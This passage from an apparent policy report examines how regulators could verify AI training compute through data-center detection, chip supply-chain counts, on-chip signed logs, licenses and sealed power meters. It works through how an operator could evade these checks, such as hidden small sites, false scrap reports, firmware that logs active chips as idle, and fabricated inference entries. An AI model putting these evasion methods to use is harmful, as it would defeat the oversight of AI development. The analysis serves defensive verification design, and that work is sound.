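Baker and colleagues also describe stronger responses, including tests that reveal more information, direct inspection of code, partial penalties and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing the example fleet would cost $4.8 million a day in lost computing time, so a regulator would need strong evidence before ordering it. But if the regulator did nothing about small discrepancies, an operator could build up a large violation from many ambiguous discrepancies.

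### Sites that aren't on the list

The verifier also needs a way to find undeclared sites, where it has no meters. Epoch AI's work shows how much an outsider can find out from mostly public information.

Epoch AI finds new data centers through news reports, company statements, social media and existing databases. It then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits can provide an exact address, blueprints and generator capacity. Successive images show when construction began and when each building was finished.

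To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures features such as the number and diameter of their fans. The basic calculation is

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly matching the figure in a permit.

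Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the example fleet's 90 MW, that means a range of 64 to 126 MW, or about 71,000 to 140,000 chips at 900 watts each. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centers are also hard to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of accelerators without obvious cooling equipment outside.

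Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is missing because of the database's scope, not because anyone deliberately hid it. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and may miss sites below 100 MW. A verifier therefore can't treat a site's absence from the database as evidence that it doesn't exist. A government with legal powers and its own satellites should be able to find more of the missing sites.

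The main problem for outsiders is finding small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one satellite classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one, though Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. A site of that size might hold 10,000 H100s and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

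A site just below 10 MW with 10,000 accelerators like those in the example fleet could still perform 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Its electricity bill might not identify it as a data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an operator actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The upper end of that range is about the size of the whole example fleet.

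Satellites might not detect some secret data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect a data center under the sea. Baker and colleagues point out that building one might require help from one of the few experienced companies, whose employees could then report it. More ordinary secret sites also involve construction workers, maintenance staff, equipment suppliers and accountants. A whistleblower program should be open to all of them and to AI researchers.

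Much of this research assumes that a government is hiding the site. A company hiding one from its own government would have a harder time, because it would depend on a grid operator, permitting offices and suppliers that it doesn't control. The regulator could demand records from all of them, but it would have much less power over a building abroad.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

Scher and Thiergart would both track chips and search for buildings, but they trust chip tracking more because distributed training could spread a run over dozens of inconspicuous sites. Chips are also closer to the activity the rules restrict, and they come from a handful of factories.

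The supply chain is especially narrow at the packaging stage, where a manufacturer joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips use, and makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory. A firm that designs its own accelerators still depends on these companies, so they hold records that the firm didn't write.

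The verifier could use those records to calculate how many chips the operator ought to have:

expected chips = chips packaged − chips delivered to others − chips scrapped.

Suppose the packaging company's records show 125,000 of the operator's accelerators. Customers confirm receiving 20,000, and inspectors saw 3,000 faulty ones destroyed, which leaves 102,000. If the declared sites hold 100,000, the verifier has to find the other 2,000, which might be in a warehouse. At 40 percent utilization, those 2,000 chips would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, so even this imperfect count limits what a hidden site could do.

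The memory makers' records provide a second count of accelerators. If, for example, each accelerator uses eight stacks of memory and the manufacturers supplied a million stacks, the packaging company should have made no more than 125,000 accelerators. To hide extra ones, the operator would have to arrange matching errors in several companies' records.

This count is vulnerable to false scrap reports. If the operator could write off 5 percent of its chips without showing them to anyone, it could remove more than 6,000 from the count. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy.

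Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The owner of Google's own TPUs is easy to identify, but a verifier would still need to find out where Google put them, using delivery and transfer records and then visits.

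A regulator would also need access to the factories' records. Much of this manufacturing takes place outside the United States, and manufacturers and their customers treat order volumes as sensitive. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically feasible but don't assess the legal and commercial obstacles.

### What the measurements could give away

A power record detailed enough to reveal training would probably also show when a run began, how long each iteration took, how often the run stopped and when it finished. A competitor could use this to guess when a new model was coming. Network taps are even more sensitive, because unencrypted traffic can include code, parts of a model or customers' data. A list of chips and their locations is less valuable to a competitor, though the operator may still want to keep it confidential.

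Releasing the data late would make it less useful to competitors, but it would also delay any warning. The example fleet needs only 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so a verifier who received the data a month late might discover the run after it had finished. Coarser data, such as monthly energy totals, reveals little about a model, but it also lacks the power rhythm that the verifier wants to find.

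Analyzing detailed data in a sealed room avoids much of this conflict. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and operates the computers, and a guard whom the operator trusts controls the space around them. The guard searches people as they leave and limits what information they can take out. The room may need metal shielding to block radio signals. The verifier can run a detailed test inside and take out only a "pass" or "fail" result.

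A single "fail" gives the verifier little to investigate. The two sides could agree to release more information after a failure, such as when it occurred and which switchboard was involved. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm, although a large model's weights would need far more space. They also suggest AI agents could examine confidential data and have their memories wiped afterward. If the operator is a leading AI developer, the verifier would presumably want an agent from someone else.

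Users' conversations need protection too, because the verifier may want to rerun some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the data, storing it locally and keeping it for only a few days. Large customers could hold their own logs, and small ones might be exempt. Alternatively, the operator could give the verifier hashes of all the data. The verifier would choose some at random, and the operator would keep only the matching conversations. Privacy is the main concern with storage, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it with a large model.

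Nuclear inspectors have handled similar conflicts for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. This preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. The second step depends on what the law already allows inspectors to do.

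### What the law provides now

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use and other figures to a European database every year. The public sees only aggregated figures. A verifier with access to the individual reports would still have only annual totals supplied by the operator. In a 100 MW data center, 10,000 accelerators running for 29 days would account for only 0.8 percent of the year's electricity. A verifier could use the reports to help identify sites, but not to determine what the chips did.

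Maksimov's *Information Is Power* reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has been running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data center operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The survey asks about energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. The agency plans a mandatory national survey, but no law requires one or sets a deadline.

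Companies publish some energy figures, usually as totals for the whole business. A 2024 review that Maksimov cites found that Google was the only one of 13 major AI data center operators to publish the electricity use of its AI hardware. A verifier could usefully compare that figure with a declared fleet, but the figure comes from Google itself.

Grid reliability rules might eventually provide better data. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads. It urged grid companies to collect detailed information, but data center owners don't have to follow its reliability standards. Maksimov wants Congress to require reporting that separates training from inference. He also wants regulators to extend the standards to large loads, which would require data centers to provide real-time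 consumption profiles. A verifier could use those profiles directly if an independent meter produced them at a high enough rate. Annual figures for training and inference would depend on the operator's own labels.

AI Now Institute's *Oversight* proposes that local governments use building permit conditions to require monthly public reports of electricity use, including whether a site has exceeded the power its utility agreed to supply. It cites Phoenix as a weak example because the city requires the supply agreement before construction but has no way to check compliance once the data center is running. Monthly totals could expose a large undeclared expansion. For now, the permits are probably more useful to a verifier, since they show where the buildings and generators are.

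Illinois will give outside auditors much more access to the company. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The first audits are due to begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise and must assess the company's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

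Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the rules on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what a framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the internal use of models. An auditor might need some computing records to check those promises, but this is much less than counting every chip or installing a sealed power meter. The audit will probably produce an annual judgment about procedures, with usage data only where it bears on them. Illinois could make the law more useful for verification by requiring developers to reconcile their training records with independent measurements of the fleet.

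The SAFE AI Act could give the federal government more access to the evidence. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

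If the final law put evaluators inside a company, they could ask about a training run while it was happening instead of reading about it in an annual report. But an evaluator at Google's offices with a login to the job database would still rely on Google's records for the run's size. To check those records, the evaluator would also need the right to enter the data centers without notice, install meters and obtain chip counts from the manufacturers.

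## What metering inside the chip would add

Meters at the building measure how heavily the chips are used, but the operator has to explain what the chips are computing. Trustworthy records kept on the chip could provide that information. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by readiness. Governments could use power monitoring now, at least to detect large amounts of computing. Counting operations inside the chip, certifying workloads and building in an off-switch still need research and development, but some of the necessary parts are already on sale.

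### From startup to license

On-chip verification begins at power-up with secure boot. A small permanent program checks the cryptographic signature on the chip's system software and loads the software only if the approving party has signed it. Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as the foundation because the system software can constrain everything the chip does afterward, including whether it keeps a log. The chip also needs a private key, which its owner can't read or replace, to sign its reports.

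With metering inside the chip, the chip itself records its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed "receipts" that describe how an input became an output. A receipt for one training step could contain hashes of the data, the program and the model, along with the number of operations. If chips A, B and C perform X, Y and Z operations toward the same intermediate result, their receipts combine into one with a total of X + Y + Z, and that total carries over to whatever uses the result next. Tracing the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from gives the total for the whole model, provided the system doesn't count shared work twice. The developer could then disclose only that the total was below a limit.

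To rule out secret training, the system software would have to write a receipt for everything the chip did, including idle time. Compute accounting could then use these receipts instead of estimates from power readings.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how to protect the count of operations. The chip creates a key pair and shares the public key before measurement begins. A protected part of the chip collects the readings and signs them with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check which chip they came from. The meter could count uses of the arithmetic units, transfers to memory, joules or clock cycles. Clock cycles are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with, but they continue while the chip waits for data, so they give only an upper limit on operations. For an accelerator in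 the example fleet running at 40 percent utilization, that limit would be 2.5 times the true figure.

Some designs add a license, a signed file that permits one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The file includes the chip's identity number, so the owner can't use it on another chip. It also includes a license number that must be higher than the last, so the owner can't use the same file twice. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which unlicensed chips drop to 1 percent of their performance. At that speed, the example fleet would need about eight years instead of 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations.

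The size of the allowance determines how much the fleet can compute before the authority can refuse a renewal. A weekly allowance would permit 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold. A daily allowance would cut this to 3.5 × 10^24, but the authority would have to issue 100,000 licenses a day.

### What exists in 2026

NVIDIA already ships accelerators that can check their software and sign reports about it, a feature called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs support attestation and confidential computing, which keeps a workload private even from the machine's owner. In April 2026, Ansari described these features as limited to jobs on a single GPU. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that NVIDIA lists as in full production, now extends them to the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts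 every connection among the rack's GPUs and processors. For a frontier training run, many such racks would still have to produce one consistent log.

Nvidia's H100 also has counters for floating-point operations, memory access and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the most vulnerable to cheating, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Two stronger designs are still proposals. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The other would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip, where it could monitor everything going in and out.

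A few partial versions exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes software from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses hardware keys to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. It also mentions a prototype device that monitors a chip through its power use. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. For licenses, the nearest commercial product is probably Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock features of an ordinary processor.

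The security of shipped hardware varies. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and trusted startup, and doubt that current AI chips would withstand a determined attacker.

Google documents similar features for TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini on sensitive data without letting Google's staff see it. Starting with Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, the machines for this service run only attested programs, and no employee can log in to run commands on them. Machines check each other's credentials before exchanging data. Google also publishes a hash of each application program before putting it into service.

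These checks depend partly on Titan, a low-power chip separate from the TPU. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains that Google uses Titan to identify and measure its machines. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* also includes Caliptra, an open-source component that gives each chip package a unique identity and can attest to its state. Petrie and colleagues suggest Caliptra as a possible starting point for a guarantee processor.

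Google therefore has working versions of verified startup and attestation, and it already logs the operations each TPU performs. Its published descriptions don't include a count that Google couldn't alter, a complete signed record of training, or a license that an outsider issues.

### Why a power trace can't identify a model

Suppose an operator tests a model for safety, fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then serves the new version. Both versions have the same layers, so they perform the same multiplications in the same order and send the same amount of data between chips. Their power use might differ slightly, because the values in a calculation affect the energy it uses, but an observer couldn't tell from the trace that the difference reflected a change in behavior.

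Better analysis can't solve this problem, because a trace holds far less information than a model. At two readings a second and eight bytes per reading, a day of data from one meter is 1.4 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, over a million times more. An enormous number of different models must therefore fit any trace, and the same is true of heat and traffic volume. A network tap can do better if it copies the weights. A hash is only 32 bytes, but the chip calculates it from the weights, so changing even one weight changes the hash.

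With a trustworthy log, a verifier could compare the hash of the model that passed the safety test with the hash of the model answering customers. Developers often convert a finished model to a narrower number format before serving it, which changes the hash. The log would have to record the conversion as a separate step so that the verifier could trace the served model back to the tested one.

Without such a log, the verifier could test a copy of the model and rerun some customers' requests on it, but only if those requests were saved. Google's Private AI Compute discards them when the session ends. For private services like this, attestation may be the only practical evidence of which model ran.

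Even a perfect log can't establish what a user intends. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for flaws in a computer system. The chip can't determine whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Outside instruments also can't stop a run. A regulator who detects a forbidden run with a power meter has to order the operator to end it or cut off the building's electricity, which would also stop all the permitted work there. An on-chip license could stop the chips without the operator's cooperation. Baker and colleagues warn that this power could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. In a milder version, a few of the operator's own chips would issue the licenses while the verifier monitored those chips. The verifier would learn of every license but couldn't refuse one.

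### Who controls the keys and the firmware

Google's attestation relies on keys installed at the factory, a Google key store and Google's reference values for what each machine should be running. This is a reasonable way to protect users from a dishonest employee or an intruder, but it gives a regulator little protection from Google, which could approve firmware that left some work out of the log. The false receipts would still carry valid signatures.

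A signed log is therefore trustworthy only to the extent that outsiders control the keys and firmware. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's keys and give the verifier authority to approve system software.

Google plans to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence, but they would be confirming only that the machines ran programs Google had endorsed. It has already gone further for Apple. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies built open-source host software for Apple's private AI service so that independent experts can inspect it. That system uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same openness on TPUs, along with a say over the keys.

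### The two routes compared

| | Metering inside the chip | Measurements at the building |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Strong versions need new chips; firmware updates could add weaker ones | Works with any chip |
| Time to deploy | Roughly 4 to 8 years for new hardware | Basic meters are available now; detecting training in a real building is untested |
| Precision | Operations for each job and the exact model, if the log is honest | Accurate total power, but only a loose limit on operations |
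| Intrusion | Reads code, data and weights, but could release only a yes or no | Reveals the timing and scale of work; requires access to the building |
| Who must be trusted | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and whoever approves its firmware | The meter's supplier, and the inspectors who check its seals |

The time estimate comes from Petrie and Aarne, who allow one to four years to add the hardware to leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. A firm like Google might be faster than average, since it designs its own chips and installs most of them itself. Replacing the example fleet's chips early would cost about $2 billion at the price assumed earlier, compared with $1 million for its building meters.

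New chips would also bring operating problems. O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms from enclosures that shut a chip down when they sense tampering. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm a century, the fleet would have nearly three a day. Each false alarm could interrupt a training run in which thousands of chips work in step.

Companies and the public may also object to government controls in hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. Concerns about privacy and security kept it from wide use.

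A verifier who had even one trustworthy figure from the chip, its clock speed, could use a power reading to set a tighter limit on how much computation is hidden.

### Secure devices beside the chip

A verifier could avoid waiting for new chips by placing a secure device next to existing ones. Petrie and Aarne see the most promise in the network card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data center. Modern cards already contain processors and encryption hardware, handle the data passing between servers, and can read the accelerator's memory directly. An operator can also swap in a card from a different manufacturer, as Amazon is doing in its Nvidia racks.

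A server's management module would be easier to replace. It already has access to power readings, but it isn't on the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false information. A card in a spare expansion slot could read the memory of an Nvidia GPU, but Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne were writing in 2025, so it would have to make an exception for the card.

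The device would need to repeat only part of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of the chip's 192 processing units. This would allow a kind of re-execution inside the server, without sending the developer's data elsewhere.

TPUs suit this approach less well, because a training run inside one pod might send little traffic through a network card. A device in the pod would have to read the TPU's memory through an interface Google designed. Google's machines already have a separate security chip, Titan, which may offer a better model. A regulator could ask for a second chip like it, with firmware the regulator approves. Google would have to cooperate, but it might not have to redesign the TPU.

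### When the log and the meter disagree

An on-chip log is also more useful alongside an outside meter. Petrie and Aarne suggest using power readings to cross-check a chip's other measurements, because someone cheating would then have to falsify all of them.

Suppose every accelerator in the example fleet keeps a signed log, and the verifier has a sealed meter on the computing equipment. The operator secretly trains a model on 30,000 of the chips for 30 days, using altered firmware that logs them as idle. All the signatures are valid. If an idle chip's share of the power is 210 watts, the log implies a load of

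(70,000 × 900 W) + (30,000 × 210 W) ≈ 69 MW.

The meter reads 90 MW. The declared work would have to use a third more power than expected to account for the extra 21 MW. The verifier still doesn't know what the 30,000 chips were doing, but it has good evidence that the log is false or the list of equipment is incomplete. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations in the month, three times the European threshold.

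A more careful operator would log the 30,000 chips as serving a declared model. The log would then imply 90 MW, matching the meter reading, so total energy would no longer reveal the lie. But the operator would have to invent a program, a model and inputs for 21.6 million chip-hours of inference that never happened. Those false entries would make up 30 percent of the log, so a random sample of ten chip-hours would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one. Re-executing a false entry might not expose it, but the verifier would have a specific claim to test, which a power reading alone cannot provide.

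Smaller lies are harder to catch. If the operator logged 3,000 working chips as idle, the meter would read about 2 MW higher than the log implied, a 2.3 percent difference that the verifier might put down to uncertainty about the declared work. Those chips could pass the European threshold in a little over three months. Requiring the operator to group idle machines together and switch them off might be one remedy. If each main switchboard fed about 1,400 chips, as at Meta's 150 MW site, the meters on two of them should then read close to zero, whereas a switchboard full of working chips would draw about 1.3 MW.
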